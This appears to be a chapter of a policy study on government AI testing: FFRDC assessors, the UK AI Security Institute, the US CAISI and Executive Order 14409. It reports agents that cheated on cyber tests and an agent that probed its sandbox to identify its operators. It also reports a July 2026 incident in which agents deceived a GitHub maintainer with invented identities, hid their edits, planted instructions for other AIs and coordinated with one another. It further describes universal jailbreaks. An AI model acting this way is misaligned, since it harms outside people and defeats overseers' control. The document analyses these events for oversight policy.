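A more modest proposal would use research centres that already work for the Defense Department. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up voluntary, classified testing of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the tests and decides which models meet the threshold. Mingyan Liu objects to this combination in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group. She argues that nobody outside the deciding agencies has both the expertise and the position to catch their mistakes. A mistake would either delay a harmless model or allow a dangerous one to be released without safeguards.

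Liu would have FFRDCs do the testing. She names four: a MITRE centre, a centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) reprints the proposal and sets out the steps. Government agencies would continue to write the classified benchmarks. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to an FFRDC, which would test it on an isolated network and keep full records. The FFRDC would then submit a classified report that rated the model against each standard as exceeding the threshold, not exceeding it, or undetermined. The NSA director would still make the decision.

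The centres have cleared staff and secure buildings, and developers don't fund them. Liu compares their role to that of the assessors who check cloud services for the government under the FedRAMP programme. Her scheme is better in one respect, because the Defense Department would choose and pay the FFRDC, whereas cloud companies generally hire their own assessors, as the Gujarat factories did.

Liu acknowledges that her staffing estimates are tentative, but they are useful for judging whether the plan could work. She estimates 20 to 30 staff-years annually for 15 to 30 evaluations, plus 18 to 28 for equipment and reporting. The total of 38 to 58 is at most about 1% of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress allows the department's FFRDCs. She puts the cost at $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

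These figures imply roughly one staff-year per evaluation. Under the executive order the government has a model for up to 30 days, so a staff-year of work would need about 12 people. A team of 30 could handle two models at a time. Developers often release competing models within weeks of each other, and a third in the same month would mean a thinner test or a delay. One staff-year is also modest for a serious study, since METR spent more than half of one on a single question at Anthropic. An FFRDC could save time by reusing its tools, but it would have to replace its tests as models mastered them.

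Liu claims that the assessors would have no stake in the result, but the case for their independence from the companies is more convincing than the case for their independence from the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would pay for the work, and the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses exists mainly to do research for the NSA. An FFRDC must fully disclose its activities to its sponsor, which also decides whether to renew its agreement. Liu accepts that FFRDCs are "not perfectly insulated" but considers them a significant improvement on an agency that checks its own standards.

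She is probably right, because a written record from a separate team would at least make an awkward result harder to ignore. But the director could overrule the assessors, and nobody outside the classified system would find out. The rule for the annual stockpile letters would be a good model for fixing this. Although the proposal doesn't include it, automatically sending the congressional intelligence committees each FFRDC report unaltered, with the director's reasons for any different decision, would make the assessors' findings much harder to hide.

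The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center at the Commerce Department. The laboratory would study how to measure AI models and would support security testing, export controls and international standards. A prototype with a few dozen researchers would cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. A full version might resemble the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million.

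Salaries under the plan would be lower than in industry, where new PhDs often earn twice the normal federal limit and senior researchers five times as much or more. The plan is to attract people instead with the freedom to choose important problems and publish the results. It cites some leading researchers who already leave companies for universities at far lower pay. This approach seems plausible for open research but would work less well for Liu's assessors, whose reports would all be classified.

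A new FFRDC takes about 12 to 18 months to set up, so existing centres have a clear advantage if the need is urgent. Federal rules also require the sponsor to have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the centre's work. Commerce would therefore still need to employ AI specialists as civil servants, and to keep them while a laboratory that paid more was hiring.

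## The UK AI Security Institute

Britain employs its AI testers directly instead of paying a contractor to run a laboratory. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the science ministry, so the staff who attack unreleased models and break into simulated networks work for a minister.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the British government announced a taskforce on large AI models with an initial £100 million. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned against a race to build ever more powerful AI, became its chair that June. In November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The government's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of ensuring that progress in AI didn't catch Britain "off guard". The institute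 would inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation, but would not be a regulator.

The institute grew quickly. In early 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, it had two dozen researchers with a combined 165 years of experience, or about seven years each. It had more than 30 technical staff by May and more than 100 by mid-2026. Its budget of £66 million a year is roughly double the US Office of Technology Assessment's in its last full year, adjusted for inflation.

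In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Neither change required a vote in Parliament.

The new name changed the institute's work less than critics feared. It has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters, how AI systems persuade people, and whether these systems identify themselves as AI when users ask. But most of its output is security work, and a later minister could narrow its remit further just as easily.

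### Staff, pay and departures

Job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, of which a special allowance made up as much as half. The top figure is close to the normal ceiling for US federal employees, so most senior recruits must have joined for reasons other than money. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an article in October 2024 explaining why he had joined and why other technical people should too. He fits Gailmard and Patty's description of a "zealot".

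The headcounts imply that roughly two-thirds or more of the technical staff in mid-2026 had joined since May 2024. The institute has had little time to find out whether it can keep people for a decade, as the nuclear weapons laboratories have.

The institute's leaders have changed often. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced the first director, Ollie Ilott. By November 2026 Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell were running the institute. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer and a former head of governance research at OpenAI, left her full-time post at the end of September.

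Some of the expertise stayed in government rather than moving to companies. Ilott now leads a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Leung became the institute's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes her move to personal circumstances.

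Leung had also been the prime minister's adviser on AI, and the government had no successor ready when it announced her departure. While she held both posts, she could pass the testers' findings to the prime minister without a formal report. Such an arrangement works well, but it can end when one person's circumstances change.

### Access without legal powers

AISI can't order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. At Bletchley, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the promise had no legal force. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had given AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it that March.

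Companies still have good reasons to cooperate. AISI finds flaws in their safeguards for free, and it argued in October 2024 that a state tester can draw on intelligence that a private firm may not see. It has research partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft and has studied training-data poisoning with Anthropic. Its staff have also attacked the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally.

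Cooperation can give AISI access that no customer has. Developers let it switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block help with hacking. With the filters on, a test couldn't separate what the model can do from how well the filters work. A law could require companies to provide unfiltered models, but a company that fought the law might provide them late and with little technical help.

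Reliance on goodwill most limits what the public learns. OpenAI has said that it checks what outside assessors intend to publish for confidential material and factual errors, but it isn't always clear whether information is confidential or merely embarrassing. AISI also disclosed little in its early years. When Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* profiled it, AISI had tested 22 models without naming them and had published only two detailed evaluations. In the tests of those 22 models, people made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards and produced more than 62,000 harmful results, a success rate of about 3.4%. Every model failed at least some of the time, but readers choosing between products couldn't tell which results belonged to which model.

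AISI has since become more open, naming the models in most of its 2026 cyber evaluations. But without a statute, it can't require a company to share training data, make its engineers available for questions or disclose models it uses only internally. The US bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would give the Energy Department some of these powers.

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has not yet passed them into law. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a committee of MPs on November 30, 2026, that he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027 to keep AI working for humanity's benefit. An international agreement could reach American and Chinese developers that a British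 law might not, but it would take longer, and Britain could give its own institute legal powers in the meantime.

In the meantime, AISI is trying to shape company behaviour through advice. In October 2026 it set out the technical practices it thinks frontier developers most urgently need, and said it would work on them with industry.

### What the tests have found

AISI's first overview of its testing, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, showed that models were improving rapidly. In late 2023, models completed about 9% of the cyber tasks AISI rated as apprentice-level. By 2025 they completed half, and one model had finished a task that normally requires ten years' experience. In biology, non-experts with an AI model were almost five times as likely as people with only the internet to write a workable plan for recovering a virus from its genetic material. On simplified tests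 of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% in two years.

AISI reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. These are tricks that get around a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. Some safeguards had become harder to break, however. For biological misuse, AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak in an earlier model and more than seven hours in another released six months later, roughly a 40-fold increase. Someone who finds a jailbreak can still share it with people who would never have found it themselves.

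The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* cautions that these results come from controlled tests and are not a forecast or an estimate of the risk in everyday use.

In 2026 AISI concentrated on hacking. It uses 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, as well as cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into step by step. On the expert-level tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4%. When most leading models pass most of the hardest tasks, those tasks do little to distinguish between them, and the ranges become more informative.

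| Range | What the model attacks | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A weakly defended company network of about 20 machines, with a planted route in. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours | Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 for a newer version. GPT-5.5: 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The newer Mythos Preview: 3 of 10. No earlier model had succeeded |
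| Zero Energy | A well-defended company network with no planted route in | GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12. GPT-6 Astra: all 11 completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol: none |

The results for The Last Ones and Cooling Tower come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI published the Zero Energy results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* on December 1, 2026.

AISI spent five months building its Zero Energy cyber range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 of computing to break in, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI hadn't seen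 in its ranges before. De Zoete wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but that uncertainty is minor compared with the doubt about how closely the range resembles a real company's network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) stresses that AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a head start. A security team that noticed an intruder in the second hour could have shut the attack down. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time under the same conditions, so the improvement between models is real.

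Twelve runs at the typical price cost about $2,000, far less than the specialist labour that went into building the range. Models improve a great deal in five months, so AISI has to start work on each new range before anyone knows what the next models can do. Its skill in building ranges is therefore more useful to it than any range it already has.

### Models that cheat

On July 21, 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating, or reward hacking, in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, a model in a hacking test might find the answer somewhere on the test system instead of breaking in to get it.

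Cheating makes a model's score hard to interpret. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 runs and reviewers find that it cheated in 15 of those passes. A score of 60% credits the model with break-ins it never performed, but counting the 15 as failures gives 45%, which is too low if the model could have passed some of those runs without cheating. The true figure is between the two, and only people who read the records of the runs can narrow the range. Those records can be enormous, so AISI has released software that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide where to look.

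In April 2026 AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. The agent worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research, even though AISI had tried to prevent this.

### The July 2026 incident

Four days after AISI published its finding on cheating, an agent in one of its tests began looking for a way to succeed outside the simulation, according to the institute's *Incident Report* (2026).

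The institute was comparing an old cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

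The worst case was an attack on an open-source project, software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. A Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change on the code-sharing site GitHub and studied the project's maintainers. It then invented several identities to press one of them to accept it. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and tried to plant instructions for other AI systems to follow. One agent posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

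A human maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. It admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

AISI had not told the agents to deceive anyone or what they couldn't do on the internet. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task, but agents with correct instructions did similar things. The agents' actions affected real people, but AISI couldn't tell how far the agents believed they were still in a fictional exercise, so the incident is stronger evidence of persistence than of malice.

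The activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it on July 28, when its security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, but by then an agent had been acting against outsiders for up to three days. The alert came from general monitoring of AISI's systems, and no one was watching the evaluation itself as it ran. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had been too slow to reconsider it.

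The institute now requires its staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and is adding finer controls on what agents can reach. It is also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and more checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route. It promised to audit past evaluations for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR. On October 1 it reported on its security changes so far and the remaining work.

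The incident shows the risk a government takes on when it tests frontier models itself. Congress barred the Office of Technology Assessment from running laboratories, so the worst mistake it could make was to publish a bad report, whereas AISI could have helped compromise software that other people rely on. AISI therefore needs security engineers as well as evaluators, and managers who will stop a test even after months of preparation. It also needs an outside body to examine its failures. METR has the skills to do this, but it depends on the same companies for access to models. No law requires AISI to commission a review or publish one.

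AISI did learn from the incident in a way it couldn't have by reading a company's report. By September 28 it had built a simulation of this kind of attack, in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned activity more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In December 2025, the government could still say that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful spontaneous behaviour.

### Who acts on the findings

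The clearest case of AISI influencing government is the warning that followed the Zero Energy result. On the day AISI published it, the NCSC issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The warning told organisations to reassess their risk, expose less to the internet and patch flaws within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC had reviewed the range's design, so its staff already understood what solving it meant. Attacks were rising, so the NCSC would probably have issued some warning about AI-assisted hacking without AISI, but this one depended on a specific measurement that the government had made itself.

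AISI also has the prime minister's attention. Its directors wrote to Burnham on November 29, 2026, and he read parts of the letter aloud to MPs the next day. They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). They also said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work for more powerful systems. Burnham published the letter and called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

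The letter got a response within a day, which is rare for an advisory body, but it gave Burnham expert support for something he already wanted to do. He had said that he would put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 plans, and a parliamentary committee report two weeks earlier had set out many of the same principles. AISI's influence will be easier to judge when it gives a prime minister unwelcome advice.

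There is good evidence that companies have fixed flaws AISI found. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its biological safeguards, some of which led to engineering fixes or to retraining its filters. Anthropic said it had restructured its safeguards because of one type of attack that the British and American testers found. Both companies gain from looking cooperative, but they described particular changes to their products, which the government's factsheet did not.

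Evidence that AISI has delayed a release is harder to find. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model days later with its own "Critical" rating for cyber capability, and AISI's results became public on December 1. The results supported that rating, but nothing in this sequence suggests that they changed OpenAI's decision to release the model. OpenAI's safeguards may well have justified the launch, but AISI's published test couldn't establish this because AISI had switched them off.

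### How independent is AISI?

In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. She credited it with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but described it as "treading a delicate path". Like the New York Fed's examiners, the institute relies on the cooperation of the companies it examines.

AISI's behaviour in the autumn of 2026 suggests that this hasn't silenced it. It named Mythos 5 as the source of most of the July attacks. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra was worse than its predecessors at staying within its limits, and six weeks later OpenAI let it test the next model before release. One would hope to see this pattern from an independent tester. Reporting high hacking scores is weaker evidence of independence, because such scores can make the developer look good as well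 as alarm the public. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that some commentators suspected the AI companies' own accounts of runaway agents were publicity stunts.

AISI's links to AI companies through staff and money are harder to assess. Its leaders have held jobs at AI companies, and since 2024 it has had an office in San Francisco, where many of its potential recruits and their other potential employers are. Anthropic and OpenAI have also contributed to the Alignment Project, AISI's grant programme for research on making AI behave as intended, which had £27 million by February 2026. The money goes to outside researchers, not to AISI's testers. Still, AISI's staff examine the same few companies that they do research with and raise money from. AISI publishes its tools, which helps outsiders check its scores but not how long its staff kept attacking a safeguard before calling it adequate.

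AISI's independence from ministers has weaker protection. Unlike the American laboratory directors, its directors have no legal right to report unaltered, and the public saw their November letter because Burnham chose to publish it. No minister appears to have suppressed any of its findings, and three prime ministers from two parties have kept it going. A short statute could protect its right to publish without making it a regulator, and would cost the companies nothing.

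### The International Network

Britain shares some of this work with other countries through a network of testing institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects its modest aim of agreeing on how to measure AI systems. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work.

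A joint exercise that AISI reported in July 2025 shows how members divide the work. Singapore led tests in nine languages of whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or helped with fraud, and Britain led the tests of hacking. Testers in the Singapore-led strand ran two models as agents and checked how well AI models could judge an agent's behaviour. They were more interested in the problems of testing agents than in ranking the models.

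This suits smaller states, because a country with ten evaluators can contribute knowledge of a language or a local type of fraud that British testers would miss, and get working methods and software in return. Agreements between two countries go further. Britain's 2024 agreement with the United States covers joint tests, shared access to models, and staff exchanges. In May 2026, AISI agreed to share research findings with Australia's institute.

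Membership doesn't give a small state AISI's access to unreleased models, however. Developers grant this access one institute at a time, so a government without its own agreement will often learn about a dangerous capability when Britain or the United States publishes the finding. It can then rerun the test on the public version, with the safeguards on.

### The joint evaluation of Kimi K3

Open-weight models remove the problem of access because anyone can download and run them. In July 2026 AISI and the US testing centre, CAISI, evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and four days before it planned to release the weights.

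| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks (overall score) | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws for which the model gained full control, out of 41 | 0 | Not reported | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

CAISI also combines results into a single scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points stronger would have odds of ten to one, or a success rate of 91%. Kimi K3's place on this scale is much less certain than the other models', because the testers estimated it from one benchmark of 41 tasks.

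Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, a range that overlaps with those of some stronger models. But the one success shows that a model most people could soon download can take over a small, poorly defended network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to do that only a few months earlier.

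Both governments might have liked the finding that a Chinese model was well behind the American ones. Other researchers can check the results on software flaws, because that benchmark is public and comes from Carnegie Mellon University. The gap in practical danger may be smaller than the gap in scores. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users can't do, while Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal could therefore find Kimi K3 more useful than a stronger model that refuses to help.

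AISI has estimated that leading open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the current lag holds, people could start downloading a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking skills between about March and June 2027, and companies would have until then to act on the NCSC's advice.

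## The US testing centre and the move to classified testing

CAISI, AISI's partner in testing Kimi K3, does much the same work with far less money and government support. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Congress has never passed a law establishing the centre, so officials have been able to rename it twice, change its remit and replace its director without a vote.

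### From safety institute to standards centre

President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and the Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute soon afterwards. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the institute test their major new models before and after release, and it ran a pre-deployment test with its British counterpart.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February and later joined Anthropic. According to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025), the institute had no part in that month's AI summit in Paris and narrowly escaped major cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team. Axios also reported a plan to keep the word "safety" in a new name,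 but in June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST (2025) told its staff that the centre would be industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI.

Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that, despite its new name, it was still testing and studying frontier models as it had under Biden (*Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, July 2026). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House had also given CAISI more to do, asking it to develop evaluations, monitor foreign AI and bring experts into government.

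CAISI's studies of Chinese models probably helped it survive, because they gave an administration that disliked AI safety rules a reason to keep the testers. CAISI published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025 and May 2026. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older. GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

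CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, although anyone running it on their own computers can get around its safeguards. CAISI's decision to report the first finding suggests that its testers weren't only trying to make Chinese models look bad.

CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, and renegotiated its older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements cover joint research and evaluations before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Later that month the Commerce Department deleted the web page describing the three new agreements and never explained why.

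### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run CAISI, but he lost the post after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department had picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring formalities. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove him, partly because it disliked Anthropic.

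The government was already in open conflict with the company. In February the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis by the Brennan Center, a law institute that is often critical of Trump.

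The concern about Burns was legitimate, since he would have overseen tests of a former employer's models. But he had also worked at OpenAI, and none of these accounts mentions that as a problem. Recusal would have been the usual remedy, and a strict rule against industry ties would have counted both jobs against him. Removing him over only one of them seems to have had more to do with politics than ethics. A researcher considering a pay cut to join CAISI now has to guess which former employers will be acceptable in a year.

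Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, resigned after about three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary (*Trump AI security agency head resigns*). If so, the department had planned a second change of leader within months of the first. Arvind Raman, who had become head of NIST on June 30, took over as acting director while still running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November 8.

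The technical staff may have turned over less than the leadership. Transformer wrote in July that CAISI was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, a former head of model alignment at OpenAI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions departures since then but gives no numbers.

### Executive Order 14409, section by section

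Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. The full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

Under the policy in Section 1, the government will work with AI companies and avoid "overly burdensome regulation", but it accepts that advanced AI creates new national security problems.

Section 2, on defending computer systems, gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening military and civilian networks and to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools. The Treasury was to lead a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Agencies also had to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force.

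Section 3 covers the testing of frontier models. It gave three agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack, set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for developers. The agencies were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks. The Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, had only a consulting role.

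A developer finishing a model that it expects to be good at hacking can ask the government to find out whether the model crosses the threshold. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as a bank that wants to find flaws in its own software. The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release.

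The developer can refuse at any stage and can release the model regardless of the test results. It is unclear from the text whether the 30 days include the time needed for the first test, which determines whether the model is covered.

The NSA director's power comes from one loosely worded sentence in the order. After describing the benchmark and the threshold, the order assigns "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the White House, CISA and others. That could mean setting the threshold, deciding whether each model crosses it, or both.

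Section 3 of the order ends with a rule that it can't be read as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, so an agency can't cite the order to make developers ask permission before a release. But the rule applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of these, its power over exports, against Anthropic.

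Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws. Under the standard provisions in Section 5, the order depends on money Congress has already approved and gives nobody rights they can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't use it to sue over a review that ran past 30 days.

An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days for review. According to the Brennan Center, Trump held that version back over worries that it would stifle innovation, and David Sacks, his former AI adviser, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order left "covered frontier model" undefined and didn't make clear which organisations would do the technical work of building the benchmark. The Treasury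 hadn't specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in 2027.

### The halt on publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. The Journal linked the instruction to growing worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. CAISI could still test models and share the results inside government.

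Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work that CAISI already did. Only days before, OpenAI, one of the companies CAISI tests, had called for strengthening the centre.

The centre still publishes some research, so the Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped. NIST's news list for the centre shows that it released its GLM-5.2 assessment on July 17 and its Kimi K3 results a week later, then reported on another Z.ai model, GLM-5.3, that came out in August. It has since published advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things, which is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

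But every model on that list since June comes from a Chinese company. The latest listed evaluation of an American model in its own right appears to be the 2024 joint test with Britain. So CAISI was publishing little about American models even before the halt, and the public mostly lost the prospect of more. The reports CAISI still publishes cover open-weight models, which other laboratories can also test. Its access to unreleased American models is much rarer, and the public no longer sees its findings on them.

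### A decision the testers didn't shape

On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version of Mythos it had just released to the public with extra safeguards. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned officials of a loophole in the models' limits on finding software flaws. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Amazon had raised concerns about Anthropic with Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing.

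CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer concluded that this work had little influence on the outcome. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while other officials argued for terms more favourable to industry. CAISI also had only a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

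Transformer relied partly on unnamed sources, and technical results may have affected the discussions in ways that outsiders can't see. Still, the comparison with Britain is awkward for CAISI. There is little evidence that AISI's work has ever delayed a release. The American government interfered with two companies' releases within weeks, but CAISI's testers had only a marginal role in both decisions, even though CAISI is in the same department as the bureau that imposed the export controls.

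CAISI's findings may have more effect on government purchasing. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to help evaluate AI systems before the government adopts them.

### A secret framework and a new name

On August 3 a White House official said that the administration had finalised the voluntary tests of hacking ability. Days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. The official gave no immediate details of what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House invited companies to a meeting about the tests.

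CBS News reported on September 10 that the White House still hadn't released the framework. Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, but secrecy about the rules is harder to defend because outsiders can't find out who sees a bad result or what the government has promised to do about it.

On September 29, the White House announced another executive order and an industry accord on "super intelligence" (Trump's preferred term for AI), which six developers joined. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration hasn't explained how it will check that they do it.

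At about the same time, CAISI was renamed for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In early October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to carry out the accord. Its four leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Scott Kupor, the official behind the Tech Force. The force has no legal authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The body's work would overlap with that of CAISSI, which also helps industry write voluntary standards.

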